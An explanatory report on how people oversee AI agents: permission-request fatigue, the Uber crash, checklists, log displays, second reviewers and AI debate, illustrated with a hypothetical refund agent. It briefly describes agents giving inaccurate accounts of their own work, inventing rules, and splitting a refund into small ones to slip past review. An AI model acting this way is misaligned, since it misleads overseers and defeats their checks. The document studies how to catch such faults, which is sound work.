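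Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people. Testers who clicked through requests without reading them may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth, in which case fatigue doesn't explain the whole drop. The testers also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs, and Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was replacing these requests with an automated check. Even so, only 17% of testers caught the command at the start, before they had had much time to tire, so fatigue can't be the main problem, and shorter sessions alone would not have made them good reviewers.

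Many users turn off some or all permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with all permission requests turned off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

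Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but users don't always interrupt because they have caught a fault. When Anthropic had its model classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% were because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The experienced users are also the people who liked the agent enough to keep using it. The figures show that they intervene more, but not whether they catch a larger share of faults.

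The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people develop approval fatigue when decisions become routine. They answer quickly and by rule of thumb, and they don't easily switch to careful analysis when a dangerous request arrives. Over months, they also lose practice at the task itself and become less able to judge the agent's work. The paper adds that developers may use people's approvals to train later agents. If tired people approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training could make agents write more fluently and confidently, which would make their mistakes harder to notice.

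The first part of this argument fits the testers' results. The long-term part rests mostly on studies of other uses of AI, and the feedback loop is possible but undemonstrated. The proposed remedies, which include compulsory breaks, rotation between work with and without AI, and requests that each cover a whole unit of work, are also untested. An employer could also watch for reviewers who take less and less time while their approval rate stays the same. However, screeners in the laboratory got faster without losing skill, so speed alone is weak evidence of fatigue. A missed planted fault is a better reason to send someone on a break. According to the paper, such monitoring is a form of surveillance, and employers may end up using it to judge performance.

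The most promising remedy for the refund agent is probably to have it request fewer approvals. Suppose it requests one for every refund, and a reviewer answers 400 a day. If the shop requires approval only for refunds above €50, and that leaves 80 requests a day, the reviewer has five times as long for each. The €85 refund for the wrong kettle would still need approval, but a mistaken €40 refund would go through without it, so someone would have to check a sample of the smaller refunds afterwards.

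### The Uber test car

Live monitoring of a system that seldom fails is the hardest case for any shift rule. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The woman in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official US investigation of the crash.

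The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the software to leave emergency braking of this kind to the operator. About six seconds before the impact, the operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up one second before the impact. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

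The operator had completed a course of at least three weeks, which included practice with jaywalking pedestrians, and had driven the same route 73 times with the software in control. The investigators ruled out fatigue. Uber required a break after four and a half hours of driving, and she had driven for only about 45 minutes of a shift that began almost two and a half hours before the crash. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it crashed, so even the European screeners' limit would not have ended her turn by then.

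The NTSB attributed her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system too little because it rarely fails. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds without incident. Each glance away that has no consequences makes the next one seem safer. Her lapse differs from the decline in Mackworth's experiments because she chose to look at something else, whereas his subjects were trying to watch and failed.

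Uber had also stopped putting a second person in the car five months earlier, and supervisors rarely watched the camera recordings of operators. In the 11 months to February 2018, supervisors identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against phones, mostly by checking after someone had raised a suspicion, so the real number may have been higher. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it brought back the second person and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds.

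One crash can't show how often people stop watching or whether these changes work. But someone who watches the refund agent live has a similar job, with hours of correct entries and a phone within reach. An eye-tracking camera would be intrusive in an office, and it could only show that the person was facing the screen. The shop could instead have the agent wait for a reviewer's decision before each large payment. The reviewer could read the case at their own pace, and a moment's inattention would delay the refund instead of letting it through.

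## Checklists and structured review

Rested reviewers with plenty of time can still check the wrong lines of a log, much as the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied often checked the wrong thing. A checklist could show reviewers where to look. Surgical teams use checklists to make sure that nobody skips a step everyone knows, such as counting the sponges, while code inspectors use them to search for faults that could be anywhere. The first use has sometimes come with large improvements, but the second has often done no better than having no list.

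### Making sure that known steps happen

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before the list was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries, some rich and some poor. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

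The researchers tracked six safety steps. With the checklist, teams completed all six for 57% of patients, up from 34%. Correct use of antibiotics rose from 56% to 83%, which probably prevented some infections. But at one hospital in a rich country, teams completed all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after they adopted the checklist, and complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Those six steps can't explain the improvement there. The team briefings that came with the checklist may have helped, or staff may have taken more care because they knew about the study.

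Ontario provided a much larger test when its government began to publish how often each hospital used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals before they adopted the checklist with about 106,000 afterwards. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The data are compatible with a fall in deaths of up to a fifth (odds ratio 0.91, 95% interval 0.80 to 1.03), but not with the near-halving of deaths in the eight hospitals.

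The two studies conflict less on deaths than they seem to. In the 2009 study's four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance. But complications in those hospitals fell clearly, from 10.3% to 7.1%, so Ontario's result still needs an explanation.

One possible explanation is how the hospitals introduced the list. In the 2009 study, a local leader ran the project at each hospital, and the researchers visited every site and pointed out where care was weak. Most Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the government did not require team training. In HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*, Urbach said that a mandatory list may achieve less than one that motivated hospitals develop themselves.

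Staff may also have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported using the list in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Leape questioned that figure in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a compulsory list in only 39% of operations. Deaths fell only among patients whose team had completed it. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because teams probably skip the list most often in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

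Finally, the 2009 study may have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and people often work more carefully when they know researchers are measuring the results. Complications fell whether or not an observer was in the operating room, but the staff knew about the study either way.

Checklist records can differ widely from what people do. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video recordings of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the patients' records. Teams completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but only 47% according to the video. The researchers counted an item on video only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so they missed any silent checks. But in nine operations the team skipped the final part of the list altogether, and the records showed it as missing in only about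 three.

Later research hasn't settled whether the surgical checklist saves lives. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review, describes a Scottish study in which deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% in relative terms, with no such improvement among patients who had no surgery. However, Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies, including one that covered 45,591 patients in 28 European countries and found no clear relationship between checklist use and deaths within individual countries.

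An employer that wants reviewers to open the order record before approving a refund shouldn't rely on a box marked "order checked". The software can log whether the reviewer opened the record, but not whether they read it. Better still, a computer can do some known steps itself. For example, it can reliably count the days since delivery, which leaves the reviewer more time to read the customer's message.

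### Checklists that guide a search

Looking for unknown faults is harder than counting surgical sponges, because nobody can list every fault in advance. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether a checklist helps with this kind of search. They asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review a code change with two security flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak encryption method.

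The researchers gave the first group no special instructions and asked the second to look for security problems. The third group received the same request and a general security checklist, and the fourth received the request and a short checklist tailored to this code and its flaws. Participants given only the request were eight times as likely to find the flaws as those given no special instructions. Neither checklist significantly improved on the request alone.

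These developers probably knew what such flaws looked like but weren't thinking about them, so one sentence was enough. A new refund reviewer who doesn't know the shop's rules might learn more from a list. The eightfold increase refers only to flaws caught. A request to look for problems may also lead people to flag sound work more often, as happened when Kunar and colleagues falsely told people that they were missing cancers.

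Older experiments on software inspection had mixed results. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers found about 43% of the defects without a checklist and 35% with one. Braz and colleagues, who summarise this and similar work, report no significant difference between the two methods. Two other experiments, on software specifications, also found no difference in the number of defects caught. In a fourth experiment, undergraduates with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms.

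That last result would matter a lot to an employer whose experts have to check every flag. But it comes from one experiment with students, and other students gained nothing from a list, so it is unclear whether novices benefit more than experts. Checklists can also be slow. In one comparison of software design inspections, people with a checklist found 70% of the defects, while people who read the design from one particular user's viewpoint found 69% in less time.

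Telling people what to do may work better than giving them a list of topics. In one of the experiments on software specifications, people who followed "scenarios", procedures for finding a particular kind of defect, found more defects than those with a checklist or no aid. *Explicit Programming Strategies* (2019) tested step-by-step procedures for programmers. Those who followed one made significantly more progress tracking down a bug than those who chose their own approach. In a design task, a different procedure led people to write more tests, but their programs didn't meet significantly more of the requirements. Few participants chose such procedures on their own, though many appreciated them when they had to use them.

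Unlike someone tracking down a bug, the reviewer of a silent fault doesn't know that anything is wrong. A rigid procedure can also hinder the search. In Peltier and Becker's study, students found a hidden figure less often when a computer uncovered the picture piece by piece in reading order than when they searched freely. A procedure for reading logs should tell the reviewer which records to compare but let them move around the log.

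### How a list narrows attention

Each item on a checklist directs attention to one thing and away from others. Similarly, when Becker and colleagues planted one letter more often than another, people looked first at shapes that resembled the common letter. Completing the list also gives people a reason to stop. A reviewer who has ticked six boxes may feel that the case is finished, even if the agent has split one large refund into four small ones and no item covers that.

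The harm depends on how many faults the list leaves out. Suppose a list raises the catch rate from 60% to 80% for the faults it covers and lowers it from 40% to 30% for all others. The list then helps only if it covers more than a third of the agent's faults. It might cover most of them when experts write it, but far fewer after an update to the agent. An employer who tests overseers by planting only faults from the list would not notice the change.

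Adding an item for every new fault can make a checklist too long to use. *Effective Technical Reviews* (2024), a guide to reviewing software, warns that teams reach this point because they keep adding items and never remove any. It recommends removing outdated items or splitting the list into several shorter ones. It also says a checklist should be short and cover every known pitfall, but these aims soon conflict. For the refund agent, separate lists for refunds and account changes might be a reasonable compromise.

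### Three studies of displays for agents' logs

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to build a list of requirements into the display of work done by Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser to carry out tasks. They ran three studies at Microsoft, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who knew about AI agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the agent's ordinary display, which lists every step with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price for a young person and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In another task, the log listed three items added to a shopping cart when the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the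 log.

The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display gave a short explanation of the answer with links to screenshots. The specification display listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct and what the agent had assumed.

| Display | Correct judgments when the agent was wrong | Correct judgments when the agent was right | Average time |
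|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had only 35 judgments and used different tasks, so some of the gap may come from easier tasks. Participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not whether the agent carried them out properly. The specification display made people compare the result with the task, but it took longer, and some participants found it hard to connect to what the agent had done.

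For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification. Clicking a requirement took the participant to the relevant log line and screenshot. A green tick marked requirements the agent had met, a yellow question mark uncertain ones, and a red cross those the evidence contradicted. Each participant judged four results with this display and four with the usual one, and half of the results were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the published averages.

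| | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right results rejected, out of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time when catching a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average confidence after accepting a right result (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

Participants caught no additional errors with the new display. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because they raised two fewer false alarms. With so few judgments, the display could still have a moderate effect in either direction.

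The change in confidence is more worrying. With the usual display, people who had missed an error were less confident than people who had rightly accepted a result, so an employer could have sent hesitant approvals to an expert. With the new display, this difference disappeared. Review time and reviewers' own impressions, the measures an employer sees most easily, would both have improved while nearly half of the errors still got through. The size of the effect is very uncertain (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88) because there were only 11 misses with each display.

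Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers filled in the list by hand but followed the agent's own account, so the display showed a tick even if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. The refund agent's log would also have produced a tick for "refund matches the damaged item". A display could instead list the requirements and let reviewers tick them after checking the evidence, though nobody has tested whether this works better. Participants also valued the list of assumptions, which could alert a reviewer that the agent had guessed which kettle the customer meant.

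### Developers' rules of thumb

People who lack a good procedure invent shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used software agents, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. The developers put much of their effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan before the agent started. They rarely watched it live, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Most of the discussion was about checking the agent's work afterwards, for which the developers used four rules of thumb. The table applies each rule to the refund agent.

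| Rule of thumb | The same rule for a refund | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| If the plan is good, the work is good | "It planned to look up the item and refund its price" | The agent looked up the wrong item |
| If the tests pass, the code is correct | "The payment system reported success" | The system successfully paid the wrong amount |
| A quick look will reveal any problem | "The summary mentions a damaged kettle" | The order contained two kettles |
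| In unfamiliar territory, trust the agent | "It must know the rules on compensation" | The agent invented a rule |

Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary because nobody can inspect everything an agent does. Some are reasonable in the right conditions. One developer argued that people could stop reading the code if they could guarantee that the tests captured everything the customer wanted. That guarantee is hard to give, and the silent faults in Dissanayake and colleagues' study all passed the supplied tests.

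Trusting an agent when its work is unfamiliar is especially dangerous for novices, because almost everything is unfamiliar to them. One developer admitted to trusting the model when it used a software library they didn't know. A novice who does the same will check only the parts of the work they already understand. Another developer gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement is little protection if both make the same mistake.

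The interviews show what experienced developers remember and are willing to describe, but not how many faults developers miss when they use the shortcuts. The interviews also took place in mid-2025, when agents handled smaller tasks than they do now. As agents take on longer jobs, reading everything becomes less practical, so people will probably rely on such shortcuts more.

### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

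A review can also require people to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. This is one form of "cognitive forcing", the use of designs that make people think before they accept a suggestion. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recommend trying such designs with agents' logs, and cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that concluded cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI.

Recchia and colleagues' participants, many of whom were guessing, still moved towards the AI's answer after committing to their own. Committing first is likely to be more useful when the reviewer can base the first judgement on evidence. In the kettle case, the software could hide the agent's refund at first and show only the customer's message and the order. The reviewer would enter the damaged item and its price (white kettle, €45). The software would then reveal that the agent had paid €85, and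 could highlight the mismatch so that the reviewer would not have to spot it.

If each entry takes 30 seconds, a reviewer who handles 200 cases a day spends an extra 100 minutes entering answers. For a long task such as writing software, making an independent first attempt could take as long as doing the work without an agent. The method also exposes only faults that affect the answer the reviewer entered, so it would not reveal a changed e-mail address.

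### A checklist for the refund agent

The following checklist is an illustration and has not been tested. For each item on the right, the reviewer checks a record that could prove the agent wrong and writes a short answer instead of ticking a box. The items on the left are poor versions of the same checks.

| Poor version | Version that demands evidence |
|---|---|
| Check that the agent understood the customer | Open the customer's message and write down which item is damaged. Is it the item in the refund? |
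| Check that the result looks right | Open the account record and find the price paid for that item. Compare it with the amount refunded. |
| Check that the refund is justified | Open the payment history and write down every earlier refund on this order. Do they add up to more than the customer is owed? |
| Check that nothing looks suspicious | List any new e-mail address, password or card from the past week. Where did the customer ask for each change, and how did the shop confirm who was asking? |
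| Confirm that the case is in order | Write down any step that you can't explain, even if it breaks no rule. If there is one, pass the case to an expert. |

A reviewer who skimmed the kettle log could honestly tick every item on the left. The first item on the right requires them to write "white kettle", and the second leads them to €45, which doesn't match the €85 refund. The third would also expose a large refund that the agent had split into small ones. The last item, meant for faults that nobody has thought of, is the weakest because a reviewer has to notice a strange step before writing it down.

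Reviewers would need practice with the list, especially in recognising what counts as evidence. The agent's summary and plan don't count. If the agent filled in the answers itself, the list would have the same weakness as the green ticks.

If the five checklist items add two minutes to each case, a reviewer with 200 cases a day would need another six hours and 40 minutes. The shop could limit the checklist to refunds above €50, but a reviewer with 80 of those a day would still need another two hours and 40 minutes, so the shop would need more reviewers or fewer cases per reviewer.

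Before paying for that, the shop should find out whether the list helps more than a one-sentence reminder. In the security experiment, a one-sentence instruction accounted for all of the clear improvement. The shop could randomly divide its reviewers into three groups: one that works as before, one that sees the sentence "Check whether the refund matches the item in the complaint", and one that uses the full list. It would then compare catch rates, false alarms and time per case. About half of the planted faults should be ones the list doesn't mention, because a list is most likely to do harm on those.

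The results can also help keep the list short. If reviewers catch wrong amounts just as well without the second item, the shop can remove it, or have the software compare the amounts once the reviewer has named the damaged item.

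## Second reviewers, help from AI and escalation to experts

A checklist can point a reviewer to the right lines of a log, but the result still depends on one person. An employer can add a second reviewer, give the first one an AI assistant, or send doubtful cases to an expert. Each of these helps only if it catches faults the first reviewer misses, but people and AI models often miss the same ones.

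### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share q of the faults. If their misses are unrelated, both miss q² of them. If they tend to miss the same faults, the share is larger:

P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

The correlation, ρ, is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the two reviewers always miss the same faults. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives a more general version of the formula for two members with different error rates. The table applies the formula to reviewers who each miss 20% of faults and wrongly flag 5% of sound work, and assumes that their false alarms have the same correlation as their misses.

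| Rule | Catch rate, ρ = 0 | Catch rate, ρ = 0.5 | False alarm rate, ρ = 0 | False alarm rate, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Two reviewers, either can flag | 96% | 88% | 9.8% | 7.4% |
| Two reviewers, both must flag | 64% | 72% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

If either reviewer can flag work on their own, the pair catches more faults than one reviewer but raises up to twice as many false alarms. If both must flag it, the pair catches fewer faults than one reviewer. As a compromise, a third person can decide only the cases on which the two disagree. If all three err independently at these rates, they catch 90% of faults and wrongly flag 0.7% of sound work.

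Misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never see each other's work, because some faults are harder to catch than others. If everyone catches the easier half of the faults and each reviewer misses 40% of the harder half, each misses 20% overall. Two such reviewers both miss 8% of faults, rather than the 4% expected if their misses were uncorrelated, so ρ is 0.25.

A second reviewer therefore helps least with the faults that are hardest to catch. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, 75% of programmers caught the billing fault and one in 12 caught the booking fault. If two programmers worked independently, at least one would catch the billing fault 94% of the time, but the booking fault only 16%.

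### Experiments on double reading

In the laboratory, a second searcher can help about as much as the formula predicts. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had 60 people look for a letter E in blurred images that imitated mammograms. One image in ten contained a target. Some people worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team whose members couldn't see each other's marks. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Two independent people as good as the solo searchers would have found about 64%. The pairs did better because each member found slightly more targets than the solo searchers did, though that difference could be due to chance. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

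The pairs also spent twice as much time on each image in total, so the experiment can't show whether a second person is better than a second look by the same person. A second look helps when the first miss was random. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, 22 people searched each display twice. When a display contained two clearly visible targets, people missed a target both times in 4.8% of displays, about as often as expected if misses were random. When one of the targets was faint, they did so in 17.8%.

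Other experiments were less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 experiments found almost no benefit from a second searcher, because the two searchers tended to miss the same rare targets. *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search* (Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips) later found that pairs missed fewer targets in a simulated mammogram task. When He and colleagues combined medical trainees' votes on lung scans, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 70.5%, though it would have reached 75.6% if the trainees' errors had been independent.

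Evidence from real screening is much stronger, although the readers are experts. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 mammograms, adding a second radiologist who couldn't see the first one's decision raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698 and of healthy women recalled from 2,312 to 2,842. That is about six more false alarms for each additional cancer found. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, a study of 28,636 women, double reading detected 94.8% of cancers and single reading 87.8%, while recalls rose only from 4.6% to 4.8%. In 5.6% of cases, the readers had to settle a disagreement by consensus or arbitration.

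Little is known about second reviewers of agents' work. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three computer-science students marked the errors in 50 logs of failed agent runs, 1,373 steps in all. Although they had practised together on other logs and had to give evidence for each error, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The project counted a step as wrong only if all three students had marked it. That rule makes the research dataset cautious, but it would let many faults through at the shop.

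An employer could also use the second reviewer's time to check work with planted faults. Chen and Howe compared the two uses with the workload held equal. In one condition, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and Chen and Howe added enough planted targets that 44% of images contained one. People in the second condition probably caught more real targets, but they also raised more false alarms, and the experiments showed no convincing difference in sensitivity. Each experiment had only seven pairs of searchers, so this is weak evidence for either method.

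### When the second reviewer relies on the first

People who share a task sometimes put in less effort, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek describes two aviation studies in which two-person crews detected no more autopilot failures than people working alone. In a study of a simulated chemical plant, two people together checked no more of the automated decisions than one person did.

Hiding the first reviewer's decision reduces the risk. In Cymek's second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a reliable partner. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors spent 8.9. In the last quarter of the task, the marks stopped, as if the partner had tired, and second inspectors found 3.1 of the nine targets on average, compared with 4.0 for first inspectors and 3.2 for people working alone. These differences could be due to chance,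 and the pairs still did about as well as those in the first experiment. But in an earlier experiment by Cymek's group, in which people had several tasks at once, second inspectors checked much less when they saw the first decision.

A second reviewer who sees "approved by Ana" on a refund may be tempted to skip the log, so the shop should hide the first decision until the second reviewer has decided. It should also score the two reviewers separately on planted faults.

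### Dividing the search

Two reviewers can also look for different faults. *Attentional Control via Parallel Target-Templates in Dual-Target Search* explains that people are often slower and less accurate when they search for two kinds of target at once than when they search for each separately. Hadjipanayi and colleagues describe an experiment by Menneer and colleagues in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person looked for a different kind.

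At the shop, one reviewer could compare items and prices while another checked changes to accounts. Only one person would then be looking for each fault. In the table above, two general reviewers with a ρ of 0.5 catch 88% of faults, so specialists would have to catch more than 88% of the faults in their own area to do better.

Some faults also fall outside either specialist's view because the evidence is split between them. If a thief changes an account's e-mail address and then collects a refund, one reviewer sees the address change and the other sees the refund. Splitting the review is safest for faults that a single comparison can reveal, and someone still has to read the whole case when money and account details change together.

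### Weighing votes by reliability

Data annotation projects often collect several answers to each question and take the majority answer. This gives careful and careless workers equal weight. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each worker's reliability and weights their answers accordingly, even if nobody knows the right answers.

The method starts by treating the majority answer to each case as provisionally correct. It compares each person's answers with the majority answers to estimate that person's catch rate and false alarm rate. It then recalculates how likely each case is to contain a fault, giving more weight to the more reliable people, and uses these probabilities to re-estimate everyone's rates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

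The weight of a reviewer's verdict comes from how often they give it on faulty cases compared with sound ones. Ana catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound work, so she is 18 times as likely to flag a faulty case as a sound one (0.90 ÷ 0.05). Cem and Dora each catch 60% and wrongly flag 20%, so each is only 3 times as likely to flag a faulty case as a sound one (0.60 ÷ 0.20), and half as likely to pass it (0.40 ÷ 0.80). If Ana flags a case and the other two pass it, the odds that it contains a fault rise by a factor of 18 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 4.5.

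| Votes | Majority decision | Change in the odds of a fault | Chance of a fault if half of cases have one | Chance of a fault if 2% of cases have one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana flags, Cem and Dora pass | Pass | × 4.5 | 82% | 8% |
| Ana passes, Cem and Dora flag | Flag | × 0.95 | 49% | 2% |

The majority would be wrong to dismiss Ana's flag or to put much faith in the other two. But when faults are rare, the chance of a fault is only 8% even after Ana's flag, so the employer still has to decide what chance justifies a closer look.

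The calculation assumes that people make independent errors, and it can fail badly if they don't. If Cem and Dora approve everything unread, the majority will approve every case. The method will then treat Ana's correct flags as false alarms and give them less weight. An employer that plants faults can avoid this by measuring the reviewers' error rates on cases with known answers.

A simpler method is to weight votes by confidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) combined the answers of small groups of people who had judged scientific claims. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time and votes weighted by stated confidence were right 65.3% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Letting such groups discuss their answers did not improve accuracy. Members were right 63.0% of the time before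 the discussion and 62.2% after it.

### Critiques and debates

Two novices who don't know the shop's rules on compensation may both approve the same wrong refund, however their votes are weighted. An AI assistant might supply the missing knowledge. Computers already helped radiologists in the 2000s by marking suspicious areas on scans. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* describes a 2008 trial in which one experienced reader with such a system found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers found 7.06, though the single reader recalled more women for further tests (3.9% versus 3.4%). Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that in earlier experiments the computer's marks improved performance when they were right and worsened it when they were wrong.

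Language models can also explain suspected errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work from 2022 in which Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better at criticising answers, but also gave answers that were harder to criticise. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a more elaborate method called debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person who could not work out the answer alone decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

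Carro and colleagues recount that early tests of debate had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. In 2023, debates did better than a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. A large 2024 study with AI models as judges found that debate gave no consistent advantage over the judges answering directly, unless the debaters had information that the judges lacked.

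Two more recent studies tested people who lacked the knowledge to judge a claim. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people without expert knowledge, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. The AI debaters could quote from scientific sources, and the judges could question the debaters over three rounds. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge in the debate condition read one exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. These debaters had no hidden sources but had more knowledge of the subject than the judges.

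Both experiments compared debate to advice from a single AI that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

| Experiment | Help | Correct before help | Correct after help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

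Debate helped in both experiments, but the judges remained unreliable. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Carro and colleagues' judges started below that because, by design, about half of them held a false general belief about the topic. The comparison also understates how well a single adviser would do in practice, because a real assistant is right far more than half of the time.

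These results may not carry over to agents. In both experiments, one debater always defended the right answer, and true and false claims were about equally common. If one action in 1,000 is faulty, an AI that must argue against every action will produce 999 misleading criticisms for each useful one. Reviewers might start to ignore the critic or reject more sound work, and neither experiment tested this. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of safeguards for agents, describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank such methods for agents in everyday use. It would make more sense for the shop to start a debate only after someone has flagged a case.

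Showing reviewers what an agent did can help them without arguing for an answer. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who saw an agent's finished run as a diagram of its steps remembered more of those steps than people who saw the chat. The diagram could reveal that the agent had read existing reviews but never used them to filter out old ones, which was hard to see in the result. It helped less when the agent mistook a fictional place in a CV for a real European one, because a diagram of the steps doesn't supply facts the reviewer is missing.

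### When the helper is wrong

A persuasive adviser can make a reviewer less accurate. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, the judge began with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge switched to the wrong answer in half of these sessions. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which stronger AI advisers persuaded judges more often, which made the judges less accurate when the advisers argued for a random side. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors in a 2023 experiment with human advisers happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

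Having an opponent argue against the adviser gives some protection against being talked out of a right answer. Rahman and colleagues' judges with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. Checkable evidence also seems to help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed with AI teammates. Players were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. A refund assistant should therefore quote the customer's message and the order next to its criticism, so that the reviewer can check the criticism against them.

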